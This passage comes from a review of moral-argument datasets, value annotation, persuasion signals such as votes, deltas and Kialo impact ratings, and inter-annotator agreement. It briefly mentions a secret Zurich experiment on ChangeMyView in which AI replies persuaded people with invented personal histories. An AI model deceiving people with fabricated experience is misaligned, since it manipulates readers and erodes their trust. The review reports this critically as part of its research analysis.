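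| Have good health | 13.6 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 27.5 |
| Have freedom of thought | 11.7 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Have wealth | 9.9 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Be holding religious faith | 4.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Be protecting the environment | 3.6 | 15.6 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Have a good reputation | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 11.1 | 2.5 |

Differences between these columns are weak evidence of national character, because they also depend on the topics in each sample. The Chinese arguments often mention stability and wealth and never mention freedom of thought, which fits a common stereotype, but the New York Times editorials never mention freedom of thought either. More than a quarter of the arguments in those editorials appeal to health because the researchers chose only editorials about the pandemic. The 100 arguments from Zhihu concern just 12 claims,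 so one or two claims about pay could account for many of the mentions of wealth.

The results for the Indian site depended heavily on the choice of topics. In the first dataset, which used the site's list of controversial debate topics for 2021, 3 percent of its arguments appealed to wealth. The figure rose to 10 percent when Mirzakhmedova and colleagues added 299 arguments from all of the site's 2022 topics. Presumably the new topics caused the increase, rather than a change in Indian values. A difference in the mix of sides can also look like a cultural difference, as it did with appeals to tradition in the experiment by Shahid and colleagues.

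Even the total number of values per argument is hard to compare across sources. Adding up the frequencies of all 54 values gives about 4.2 per argument for IBM, 1.6 for the New York Times and 1.5 for the Nahj al-Balagha. The low figure for the Nahj al-Balagha might reflect a more focused style of moral reasoning, but some of the difference may come from stricter checking. An expert reviewed all the arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha and the New York Times, which the researchers considered complicated enough to need it, but only doubtful cases from the other sources.

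Kiesel and colleagues intend their data for training and testing programs on varied sources, and they warn that no part of it is meant to represent a culture. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues repeat the warning for the larger dataset. The warning matters for steerable pluralism because a developer who used the Zhihu column to steer a model toward Chinese values would mostly be steering it toward what people said about those 12 claims.

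### How classifiers did on unfamiliar sources

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues trained several classifiers, which are programs that assign labels, to identify the values behind the IBM, European and Indian arguments. They tested the classifiers on new arguments from those sources and on arguments from sources missing from the training data. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) with recall (the share of correct labels that the classifier finds) and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

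After training on the main data, the language model Llama 2 scored 0.53 on new arguments from the familiar sources, 0.35 on the Nahj al-Balagha and 0.28 on the New York Times. On Zhihu, which the researchers set aside for tuning rather than for the final test, it scored 0.43, compared with 0.51 on tuning data from the familiar sources.

The lowest score was on the New York Times, although most of the training data was American. Cultural distance therefore can't fully explain the low scores, and differences in genre and topic probably matter at least as much. The New York Times and the Nahj al-Balagha are also harder because they have fewer value labels per argument. Assigning every value to every argument scores 0.26 on the main test but only 0.15 on the New York Times and 0.13 on the Nahj al-Balagha.

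The system that won a public competition on this data found 62 percent of the correct labels on both the main test and the Nahj al-Balagha, but its precision fell from 0.51 on the main test to 0.23 on the Nahj al-Balagha. It kept assigning many values to texts whose official labels contain few. It may have attributed modern political values to old sermons, or reproduced the high number of labels per text in its training data.

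The earlier dataset gave a more encouraging result. Kiesel and colleagues trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on American arguments alone. Across 20 broad categories of values, it scored 0.34 on new American arguments, 0.37 on Chinese ones, 0.38 on African ones and 0.41 on Indian ones. They took this as first evidence that a single set of values can work across cultures. The evidence is weak because every score measures agreement with annotators in the United States, so a model that misread a Chinese argument in the same way they did would be scored as correct.

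BERT and Llama 2 are now far behind the best models. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic system for labelling values in Chinese debates. The system scored 0.82 against human labels, while GPT-4o without the paper's additions scored 0.64 and BERT 0.25. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the paper used only ten values and its system could look up examples that people had labelled. But current systems can evidently reproduce human value labels in Chinese much better than the older results suggest.

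### What translation and reformatting remove

Every entry in the two value datasets has one claim, one premise and a stance. Few of the sources from outside the United States came in that form. Researchers picked out key points in Zhihu users' answers, paraphrased them, translated them by machine and corrected the English by hand. Kiesel and colleagues doubt that this procedure is good enough for future datasets. The claims in the African editorials were mostly implicit, so the researchers had to piece them together from several sentences.

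The Nahj al-Balagha needed the most work. It is a collection of Arabic sermons, letters and sayings that tradition attributes to Ali ibn Abi Talib, a revered early leader of Islam. The researchers worked from Farsi translations, copying 181 premises word for word and condensing another 121 from longer passages. They later left out 23 of these 302 as unclear. They worked out the matching claims themselves and reworded a few premises into objections to better balance pro and con. They then translated the entries into English by machine, and native Farsi speakers reviewed them. American or other Western annotators therefore judged the values behind text that had been translated twice, from Arabic to Farsi and from Farsi to English.

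A bare premise omits the speaker's authority, which can be part of the argument. For a believer, the fact that Ali said something can be a reason to accept it. The pro and con form also turns advice into a dispute. One entry opposes helping the poor in secret on the grounds that open giving teaches others to do the same. A single entry can't express the view that charity should be secret in some circumstances and public in others.

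The European forum accepted proposals in the EU's 24 official languages, but the researchers were short of time and used only those written in English. The data therefore excludes, for example, proposals about migration written in Polish or Greek.

Translation can also make a corpus look more diverse than it is. For *Winning with Less for Low Resource Languages* (2025), researchers translated 112 short German texts into Persian by hand. A program can learn from the translations to find claims and premises in Persian. But the questions and reasons are still those of the German writers, so the translations don't show what Iranians argue about.

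### Schwartz's value categories

Both value datasets build on the work of Shalom Schwartz, whose categories Shahid and colleagues also used. Schwartz defines a value as a belief about desirable goals or ways of behaving. It applies across situations, guides how people judge actions and events, and is ranked against the person's other values. Security and independence are values in this sense, while thirst and a preference for blue ties are not.

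Schwartz's ten basic values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, placing compatible values near each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Power and achievement, which serve oneself, are opposite benevolence and universalism, which serve others. Self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition. Kiesel and colleagues used a finer version with 54 values in 20 categories. Their annotators imagined asking the arguer "Why is that good?" and judged whether an answer such as "Because it is good to be just" would fit.

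The case for using these categories across cultures is fairly strong. To compare cultures, Schwartz derived them from needs that all individuals and societies have, and researchers have tested them in many countries over decades. Other scholars combined twelve lists of values from different fields and found that the lists overlapped heavily. Of the 54 values, 41 correspond to items in the World Values Survey, which has asked people in 51 territories about their priorities. A researcher could therefore check whether the values in a set of Chinese arguments resemble those that people in China report in interviews. Comparing the sources also requires some shared set of labels.

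One objection is that the list was incomplete even for mostly American data. Kiesel and colleagues compared it with a sample of their arguments and with three other lists, and added nine values. One of these, having a comfortable life, was the third most common value in the larger dataset. They also invited annotators to report missing values. Most of the 48 suggestions fitted under existing values, which is reassuring, but annotators in the United States are not the most likely to notice what an American reading of a Chinese or Islamic text leaves out.

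The labels are also very broad. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues give six examples of arguments that appeal to being just. One opposes torturing rapists because many accusations are false. Another says that nobody can blame the grandchildren of slave owners, and a third says that regulating income is useless if income doesn't determine a person's standard of living. People could agree that justice matters most and still disagree about all three. A model given only the label couldn't determine which conception of justice the arguer holds.

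Schwartz's ten values fit religion especially badly. They put religious faith under tradition, together with respect for custom, although some religious people reject the customs around them because of their faith. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ten values can't cover every religious or culturally specific value. Only one in ten arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha, a religious text, has faith among its final labels. The reasons in the extracted premises may be mostly worldly, but Mirzakhmedova and colleagues point out that Western annotators may misread the values in texts from other cultures. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

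Some researchers have started from local categories instead. *C-VARC* (2025), a collection of Chinese value rules, divides values into national, societal and personal ones. Its national values include governance and collective goals, which are not separate categories in Schwartz's list. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026) tests language models on dilemmas based on Pancasila, the five principles of Indonesia's state ideology. Such categories may capture distinctions that Schwartz's miss, but they are not neutral either. Pancasila is official doctrine, and China's government sorts its "core socialist values" into the same three levels as C-VARC. A model that follows such a scheme may represent the state's account of its citizens' values better than the views of citizens who disagree with that account.

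### New argument data in other languages

Several datasets from 2025 and 2026 contain arguments originally made in languages other than English. *Swiss4Arg* (Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues, 2026) uses the official arguments for and against 53 proposals on which Switzerland voted between 2019 and 2025. Its most useful change is that the researchers didn't choose the questions. The government publishes the arguments in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 38,000 speakers. The two sides are nearly balanced, with 1,461 segments for yes and 1,420 for no.

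On same-sex marriage, for example, the opposing committees argued that sperm donation for lesbian couples would deprive children of a father, and the government replied that the state should not prescribe how people organise their private lives. These are carefully edited statements by Swiss institutions and campaigners, so they show which reasons those groups considered worth printing rather than how ordinary voters talk.

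Because all four versions have the same content, Conrad and colleagues could also separate language from culture to some extent. Three native speakers per language marked claims and premises. French and German annotators agreed with each other about as well as annotators within one language did, and the largest disagreements came mainly from one Italian annotator who marked claims nearly everywhere. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without special training, did slightly better at this task in Romansh than in German or French, so current models do not necessarily perform worse in a language with few speakers. However, the labels concern argument structure, and people who agree on which sentence is the claim may still disagree about the values behind it.

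Two Arabic collections have appeared. *TTLab at Daleel 2026* (Verma, Abusaleh and Mehler, 2026), a paper by a competing team, describes the first public competition on finding arguments in Arabic text, which used about 1,000 paragraphs from debates and editorials. The labels mark the type of support a passage offers, such as an anecdote, testimony or statistics. After training on debates, the team's model scored an F1 of 76.2 (out of 100) on debates but only 54.5 on editorials. Because both genres were in Arabic, the gap supports the suspicion that genre caused much of the trouble with the New York Times.

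For *Neural Classification of Argument Elements and Styles in Arabic Competitive Debates*, Al Zawqari, Ahmed and colleagues recorded 80 hours of debates with participants from 29 countries, a much wider geographical range than the value datasets have. But the debates are competitive and in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that people learn at school, so they favour educated speakers. The researchers also took their labels from Aristotle and the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, so they classify Arabic arguments using Western categories.

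*DEBISS* (de Souza, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) recorded 67 students in Brazil debating in Portuguese in small groups. The students defended their own opinions and said at the end whether they had changed their minds, which makes the recordings better evidence of belief than a contest with assigned sides. But all were first-year computer science students at one university, and they discussed only the effects of generative AI on society.

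For languages with little data, having a model write the missing arguments would be much cheaper, but those arguments may emphasize different values than human ones do. Li and colleagues had five AI systems debate, in Chinese, 60 topics from a collection of real Chinese competitive debates. On average, only about two of the three most prominent values in an AI debate were also among the top three in the human debate on the same topic.

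The AI systems also spread their appeals across more values than human speakers did. The researchers measured this spread by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of an utterance's value appeals that goes to each of the ten values. Entropy is 0 when all the appeals are to a single value and rises as they spread out. It averaged 1.25 for human speakers and between 1.47 and 1.55 for the AI systems. In a debate on whether love is a necessity for humanity, the human speakers concentrated on universalism and benevolence, while one AI system also appealed to pleasure, conformity, achievement, security and several other values.

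In blind comparisons that included a human debate, 120 members of university debate teams chose it as more focused 74 percent of the time. A corpus of generated Chinese debates could therefore contain all ten of Schwartz's values and still poorly reflect which ones Chinese debaters rely on.

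## What votes and changes of mind measure

Debate archives also record how readers reacted to the arguments. Researchers can use these reactions to score each argument without paying anyone to grade it.

A high score can mean several things. Suppose someone posts that eating meat is fine, and someone else replies by describing their visit to a slaughterhouse. The reply is persuasive if it changes the poster's mind. It is well argued if its premises are plausible and support its conclusion, even if it persuades nobody. It is popular if many readers like it, perhaps because they were already vegetarians. Changed minds and approving readers can't settle whether eating meat is wrong, just as a low score among slaveholders wouldn't have shown that an argument against slavery was mistaken.

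The platforms' four main signals differ in who gives them and what they ask:

| Signal | Who may give it | What the site asks |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org vote | Any member | Which debater did better on each of four criteria, and which side the voter agreed with before and after |
| Delta | A user whose view changed, usually the poster | Which reply changed the user's view, and how |
| Kialo impact vote | Users of a discussion with voting turned on | How much the claim matters to the one above it, from 0 to 4 |
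| Reddit upvote | Any user with an account | Nothing |

Votes on Debate.org came closest to addressing moral rightness, because voters stated which side they agreed with, but their answers show only what they judged to be right.

An argument can be more or less persuasive than its quality would suggest. *Changing Views* (2019), a study of ChangeMyView, notes that people sometimes run out of arguments and keep their belief anyway. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that language models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favoured, but a model acting as judge tended to rate their arguments for the other side as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Since the judge was also a language model, it's unclear which arguments were really better.

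### Debate.org votes and the voter's beliefs

The debater with more points won on Debate.org, but a voter could find one debater's arguments more convincing and still give the opponent more points overall for better sources, conduct and spelling. Voters could also see the debaters' profiles, so they often knew whether an atheist or a Christian was speaking.

Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, tested how well they could predict individual votes from the voter's beliefs and from the debaters' language. For politics, they used debates between a liberal and a conservative, and predicted which debater would get more points from each liberal or conservative voter. For religion, they used debates between people of different religious ideologies, such as an atheist and a Christian. They kept only voters who shared a debater's ideology and had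 changed their stance, and predicted which debater had convinced them.

Their measures of belief were whether the voter and debater had the same ideology and how similar their answers on the site's "big issues" were. Their measures of language included length, politeness, swear words and exclamation marks. This table gives the percentage of correct predictions with the best set of measures of each kind:

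| Ideology and outcome | Debates | Always guessing the more common winning side | Beliefs only | Language only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political: who got more points | Politics | 50.9 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 81.8 |
| Political: who got more points | All topics | 51.8 | 74.0 | 56.9 | 75.2 |
| Religious: who changed the voter's mind | Religion | 56.1 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| Religious: who changed the voter's mind | All topics | 57.3 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 65.7 |

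In the politics debates, a program that only checked whether the voter and debater had the same ideology was right 80.4 percent of the time. The language measures were crude, and a current language model would surely analyze the debates better, but it could not match that accuracy from the text alone. Voters who read the same debate often chose different winners, and a program that uses only the text has to make the same prediction for all of them. Durmus and Cardie calculated that this limits any text-only method to 75.35 percent accuracy.

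The general conclusion that prior beliefs matter more than language is weaker for changes of mind. In the religion debates, measures of prior beliefs and measures of language did equally well. One possible reason is that voters can give points to a debater they already agree with, but that debater can't convert them. The two tests also used different kinds of ideology, so the comparison is inconclusive.

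The effect of ideology on votes may not all be bias. A conservative debater may start from premises that conservatives find plausible, and a conservative voter who prefers that argument may be judging it carefully. Either way, the score depends on who was in the audience.

Suppose an argument about euthanasia convinces 60 percent of religious readers and 20 percent of secular ones. If four-fifths of the audience is secular, it convinces 28 percent of readers (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60). If four-fifths is religious, it convinces 52 percent (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20). A reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, could therefore rate the same argument as weak if trained on the first audience's votes and fairly strong if trained on the second's.

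There is less evidence about whether people with the same politics agree on which moral arguments work. *The Moral Debater* (2022), a study of computer-generated moral arguments, had six participants judge which arguments were effective. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W (1 means identical rankings), was 0.29 overall, 0.35 among the liberals and 0.51 among the conservatives. The paper interprets this as a sign that people of similar ideology agree more. But W tends to be higher in small groups. For random rankings it averages 1 divided by the number of raters, which is about 0.17 for six people and 0.33 for three. If the six were evenly split, the liberals agreed about as much as people ranking at random would, and only the conservatives' result supports the paper's interpretation.

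### What wins a debate, and how predictable it is

Researchers who want a cleaner measure can ignore the points and use only the votes for more convincing arguments, as Li, Durmus and Cardie (2020) did in *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion*. The average debate had only eight votes, so they dropped ties and debates decided by one vote. They also removed forfeits and very long debates, which left 2,606 of about 78,000.

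A program labeled each sentence in the debates as, for example, a fact, a value judgment, a proposed policy or testimony. Testimony, such as an account of the debater's own experience, was more common on the winning side, and policy proposals on the losing side. In one debate about gay marriage, the debater who got more votes argued from their own life, saying that they had made mistakes like everyone else and were not dead. The opponent quoted the Bible's condemnation of homosexuality.

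Personal experience can be good evidence in a moral argument, especially about how a rule affects people. But readers can't easily check it, as the invented personal histories in the Zurich experiment on ChangeMyView showed. The program's labels were also unreliable. Only about 64 percent matched the label given by at least one of two human annotators, and the program labeled a polite remark about an opponent's insight as testimony.

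People who read the same debate often disagree about who argued more convincingly. Rescala and colleagues used 4,871 votes on their 833 political debates, where voters could choose either side or a tie. Individual voters agreed with the majority 60.7 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 did about as well as a typical voter, at 60.5 percent, while three weaker models scored between 25 and 43 percent.

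Those models are now old, but the newer ones in the study by Elbouanani and colleagues also agreed with Debate.org's voters only a little more than half the time. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different debates and tests, but it suggests better language skills haven't made the votes easy to predict.

Rescala and colleagues also tested whether models could guess which side a particular voter agreed with after reading a debate on abortion, gay marriage or the death penalty. Given the debate and the voter's profile, GPT-4 was right 44.4 percent of the time and paid workers 39.9 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. Combining the guesses of all four models raised the figure to 46.9 percent. The workers had to explain their answers, and the researchers judged the explanations to be of high quality, so carelessness probably wasn't the main reason for the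 workers' low accuracy.

### Deltas on ChangeMyView

A delta records persuasion more directly than a bystander's vote does, because it usually comes from the person whose view the reply was meant to change. But it is also one person's judgment, which Li and colleagues mention as a disadvantage compared with Debate.org's larger audience.

A missing delta is weak evidence that a reply was bad. Tan and colleagues found that in about 70 percent of active discussions, the poster awarded no delta. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were also three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. This pattern held even for people challenging a view on the forum for the first time, so it doesn't seem to be due only to regular users arriving early and arguing better. Perhaps the early replies made the best points, and posters saw no reason to award a second delta for the same argument.

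Challengers who exchanged a few messages with the poster succeeded more often than those who wrote once, but after five rounds they had almost no chance. None of the 129 who wrote six or more replies succeeded.

People who had made many attempts won deltas more often, but their success rate didn't rise over time. This suggests that people who were persuasive from the start stayed longer, though they may also have moved on to harder posts. Reputation could help too, because the forum publishes a leaderboard of deltas, and the study can't separate the effect of reputation from that of skill.

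Tan and colleagues studied wording by comparing pairs of replies to the same post. The two replies in each pair used similar words, but only one had won a delta. The longer opening reply was the winner about 60 percent of the time. Predictions based on comparing each reply's vocabulary with the original post's were right about 65 percent of the time. Winning replies used more content words that the poster hadn't used, which may mean they brought in new considerations. They also had more links and calmer language.

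In the thread about speed limits, the delta went to the longer reply, which described how quickly a driver at the limit catches up with a car going 40 miles per hour, and not to the shorter reply with the courtroom quarrel. We can't tell from this whether length itself persuades people, because longer replies usually contain more reasons. Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these patterns are causal.

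Researchers also can't infer which argument persuaded someone unless that person explains it, as *Changing Views* points out. A poster may have read twenty replies, become less certain with each, and given the delta to the last one.

### Small changes of opinion

A delta also doesn't record how far someone's view moved. Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, measured smaller changes. In their experiment, 637 paid workers took a ten-question personality test, then used a slider to answer questions such as whether the death penalty should be allowed, read an argument, and answered again. Some read a balanced summary from ProCon.org. Others read a short exchange from an online forum, which was either mostly factual or mostly emotional. Other topics included abortion, gay marriage and gun control.

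Across 5,185 responses, people who started near the middle moved by 0.51 points on average, and people who started near either end moved by 0.43. The paper gives the slider's range as −5 to 5 in one place and 1 to 5 in another, but the difference between the groups is small on either scale. Balanced summaries moved people more than either kind of forum exchange. No control group answered twice without reading anything, so some of the movement may come from people not placing the slider in exactly the same spot twice.

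Knowing a person's personality helped most in predicting how emotional arguments would change their opinion. Lukin and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a person's opinion would move far in one direction, far in the other, or not much. Adding the five standard personality traits raised the program's F1 from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional exchanges, from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual exchanges, and from 0.51 to 0.52 for balanced summaries.

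The paper's experiment suggests that two audiences with the same opinions but different personalities could react differently to the same emotional argument. It doesn't show that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more easily convinced by emotional arguments, as the paper concludes, because a trait can improve predictions whether it makes people easier or harder to persuade. Debate.org's profiles listed religion and politics but not personality, so researchers can't correct for personality's effect on its votes.

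### Impact votes on Kialo

Kialo's users rate the impact of individual claims rather than whole debates. In *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact*, Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie (2020) collected 47,219 claims on 741 topics, with 241,884 impact votes. The votes leaned toward higher ratings, with 46 percent for high or very high impact and 29 percent for low or no impact.

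More than half of the claims had fewer than three votes, and only 15,017 had at least five. Voters often disagreed about those, and even after the researchers merged the five ratings into three, only 7,386 claims had a rating that more than 60 percent of voters chose. The researchers dropped the rest to get reliable labels. This is reasonable for training a program, but it removes many of the claims that divide people, which may be the most interesting ones for pluralistic alignment.

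In a debate on torturing prisoners for information, most voters gave a very high rating to the claim that harming a defenceless person is morally wrong. A claim below it, that officials may not legitimately harm someone without due process, got mostly low ratings. Those voters may still accept due process, because an impact vote combines a claim's truth with its relevance, and a legal point may add little to a claim about what is morally wrong. It is also impossible to tell from the votes whether someone who gave the first claim a low rating found it irrelevant or approved of torture.

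Voters sometimes rated the same claim differently in different parts of a discussion. To measure how much the surrounding debate matters, Durmus and colleagues trained BERT to predict whether voters had found a claim impactful, moderately impactful or not impactful. The model scored an F1 of 51.5 out of 100 when given only the claim's text. Adding the claim directly above it raised the score to 54.0, but this gain was not statistically reliable. Adding the three preceding claims raised the score to 56.0, a statistically reliable gain.

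The improvement is modest, and some of it may come from the preceding claims making the topic clearer. But a much simpler program that used only the votes on the claim directly above scored 46.6, compared with 24.6 for always guessing the most common rating. Claims under highly rated claims tended to get high ratings too. Perhaps people add better claims where the discussion is already good, or voters who liked one claim were generous to the next. Either way, anyone who uses a claim's score without its tree is treating part of the tree's effect as a property of the claim.

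### Upvotes on Reddit

Upvotes are the hardest of these signals to interpret. Reddit doesn't ask users why they upvote a comment, and they may do so because they think it is correct, because they find it funny, or because it insults someone they dislike.

Votes also affect which comments people see, because upvotes change the order in which replies appear, as Tan and colleagues note. Suppose two replies are equally good, and one in ten people who read either reply upvotes it. If an early vote puts one at the top, where 500 people read it, and only 100 scroll down to the other, they end up with 50 and 10 upvotes. A model trained on these scores would learn to rate the first reply as five times better. Crowd verdicts on AmITheAsshole, a forum where users judge who was in the wrong in a personal conflict, can be skewed in the same way.

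The public score also doesn't show who voted, so researchers can't check whether a comment about abortion was popular because it persuaded opponents or because most of its readers already agreed with it.

### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

OpenAI used ChangeMyView to compare its models' persuasiveness with people's, in a test described in its *o3-mini System Card* from early 2025. The company collected posts and persuasive human replies from the forum, then had its models reply to forum posts. One sample post argued that guests should take off their shoes by default because shoes carry dirt and germs. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings.

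The result was the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply was rated higher than a randomly chosen human one. It was roughly 80 to 90 percent for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI described the models as being in the 80th to 90th percentile of humans, below the level it considered clearly superhuman, which was well above the 95th percentile. Based on this and other tests, it rated o3-mini's persuasion risk as "medium".

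The test measured how persuasive a reply looked to evaluators, not to the people who had posted the views. Nobody had to change their mind, and no poster gave an AI reply a delta. An evaluator who already disliked shoes indoors might have given a low rating to a reply that would have worked on the poster. The percentile also doesn't measure the size of the advantage. If every human reply got a 3 and every AI reply got a 4, the models would score 100 percent with an advantage of only one point. The secret Zurich experiment came closer to measuring persuasion because it counted deltas from real posters.

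OpenAI no longer formally uses the test in its release decisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) said the company would handle persuasion outside the framework it uses to track severe risks, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Axios's *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop specifically evaluating how persuasive its models are.

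Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. One is that the harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Another is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual shift in public opinion would not easily meet either criterion.

Some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. The published percentiles are nearly two years old, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

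### The case for using votes

Votes still have advantages as data. Debate.org and Kialo together supply more than 400,000 of them, far more than expert raters could produce. The votes also come from disagreements that people chose to have, without being paid for their opinions. On ChangeMyView, several people try to change the same person's mind about the same view, which gives researchers comparisons that would be expensive to arrange in a laboratory.

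The best way to account for differences between audiences is to model the votes together with the voters' beliefs. In the euthanasia example, a researcher who knows each voter's religion can record both success rates, 60 and 20 percent, instead of a single score of 28 or 52. Anyone can then calculate the rate for another audience, such as 40 percent for an evenly divided one. Someone still has to decide which audience should count, but that decision is now explicit.

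This requires a lot of data per argument, or a way of combining arguments. The average debate has eight votes and four-fifths of the site's users are secular, so one would expect only one or two religious voters per debate. Researchers therefore have to look for patterns across many debates. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* adapts a method from exam scoring that separates a question's difficulty from each pupil's ability. It treats everything one debater wrote as a single item, like an exam question, and predicts whether a particular voter gave that debater more points.

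Results from Rescala and colleagues suggest that profiles contain useful information that models and people don't extract on their own. A program trained on other users' profiles and votes correctly predicted people's pre-debate stances 55.3 percent of the time, compared with 42.8 percent for GPT-4 and 39.3 percent for paid workers. The comparison somewhat favors the trained program, because its data could include a user's declared position on abortion when predicting that user's stance in an abortion debate.

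People's beliefs still affect the results in newer experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 after reading either a debate between AI systems or advice from a single one. Debate had an advantage of 15.2 percent among people with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic, but only 4.7 percent among sceptics. The researchers could check the answers against the facts to see whether a debate had moved people towards the truth, whereas for a debate about euthanasia they would have had only the votes.

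## How reliably people label moral arguments

Votes and deltas record how users reacted to an argument. Most of the other labels in an argument corpus come from annotators, who answer a set question about each argument, such as which values it appeals to. These labels are useful only if they depend mainly on the argument rather than on who read it. Researchers usually check this by giving the same arguments to several annotators and measuring how often they agree.

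### From guidelines to a final label

Researchers usually write guidelines that define the labels, choose and train annotators, collect several labels for each argument, and merge those labels into one.

For Webis-ArgValues-22, Kiesel and colleagues hired Mechanical Turk workers who were in the United States and had a good record on earlier tasks. Each worker could do only three tasks at first, and the researchers rejected about 5 percent of this trial work because the workers had ignored the instructions. They then chose 27 people to label most of the arguments.

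At least three workers read each argument and answered 54 yes-or-no questions, one for each value. According to the guidelines, one to five values were typical, and workers should avoid choosing more than ten. Workers took 2 minutes and 40 seconds per argument on average, or about three seconds per question, including the time spent reading the argument. For example, they had a few seconds per value to decide whether the argument that austerity will help to reduce the country's deficit appeals to having no debts, to having a stable society and to being responsible. The final labels include all three. Slower labelling would have been expensive, because the work already took the equivalent of 90 eight-hour days.

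Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used the same procedure for Touché23-ValueEval, but only 13 of the 27 workers returned. They gave 774,360 answers about 4,780 new arguments, so about half of the dataset's labels depend on their judgment.

### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of questions on which two people give the same answer. It is misleading for rare labels, because two people who nearly always say no will agree most of the time whatever they read. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

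alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The observed disagreement is how often two labels for the same argument differ. The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the labels for all arguments would differ.

Suppose two people read 100 arguments and mark whether each appeals to forgiveness, a rare value. Both say yes to 2 arguments, both say no to 92, and they differ on 6. Their raw agreement is 94 percent, so their observed disagreement is 0.06. Of their 200 labels, 10 are yes and 190 are no, so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × (10/200) × (190/199), or about 0.095. Alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.095, or about 0.37.

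Two people who agree on yes-or-no labels for 94 of 100 arguments can have very different alphas, depending on how often each label is used. If both say yes to 47 arguments and no to another 47, and differ on the other 6, alpha is 0.88. If one person says no to everything and the other says yes to 6 arguments, alpha is slightly below 0. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.8, and to draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

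Many studies report a kappa instead, usually Cohen's for two annotators or Fleiss' for more. Kappas estimate chance agreement slightly differently, but 1 still means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance.

For Webis-ArgValues-22, alpha averaged 0.49 across the 54 values, well below Krippendorff's threshold. The average value applies to about 8 percent of the arguments. If workers assigned values at that rate, an alpha of 0.49 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 92 percent, which would make the labels look much more reliable. Kiesel and colleagues found that most of the disagreement arose because workers had difficulty handling 54 values at once, and that they sometimes confused values despite having descriptions of them.

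Annotators still often disagree when they choose from a shorter list of values. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators read short Russian texts about various situations and picked the main value in each from Schwartz's basic ten. Two annotators labelled each of the 1,000 texts, and they chose the same value 62.4 percent of the time (kappa 0.58).

### How MACE merges the labels

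Both value datasets combine the annotators' answers into one final answer for each argument and value using MACE, an algorithm that gives more weight to annotators it estimates to be reliable. A majority vote would have counted careless and careful workers equally.

MACE assumes that every question has one true but unknown answer. It also assumes that each annotator gives this answer with some probability and otherwise answers from habit, regardless of the argument. MACE starts by guessing these probabilities and uses them to estimate the true answers. It then re-estimates each annotator's reliability from how well their labels fit those answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

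Suppose Ann gives the true answer 90 percent of the time, Ben and Carl do so 20 percent of the time, and all three otherwise say yes or no at random. Ann is then right 95 percent of the time and the others 60 percent. Ann says that an argument appeals to religious faith, and Ben and Carl say that it doesn't. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the probability that yes is correct is:

(0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.89

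Ann's label therefore outweighs the other two. But MACE estimates reliability only from the pattern of labels, without the true answers, so someone who often disagrees with the rest tends to be rated unreliable. If Ann were the only religious annotator and regularly noticed appeals to faith that the others missed, MACE could rate her as careless and give her labels less weight, even though she was right.

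The researchers also corrected some results by hand. In the first dataset, MACE assigned more than ten values to 48 arguments, and Kiesel and colleagues kept only the five to seven most prevalent for each. In the second, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues rechecked 727 arguments, partly because claims that mention values had confused some workers.

### Argument types, moral foundations and quality

People also find it hard to label the type of reasoning in a moral argument. *EthiX* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) labels 686 arguments from 22 ethical debates on Kialo, using eight classes: arguments from example, values, positive consequences, negative consequences, cause to effect, expert opinion, alternatives and analogy. Annotators chose labels by answering a branching series of questions, such as whether the argument relies on somebody's opinion and whether its conclusion recommends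 an action.

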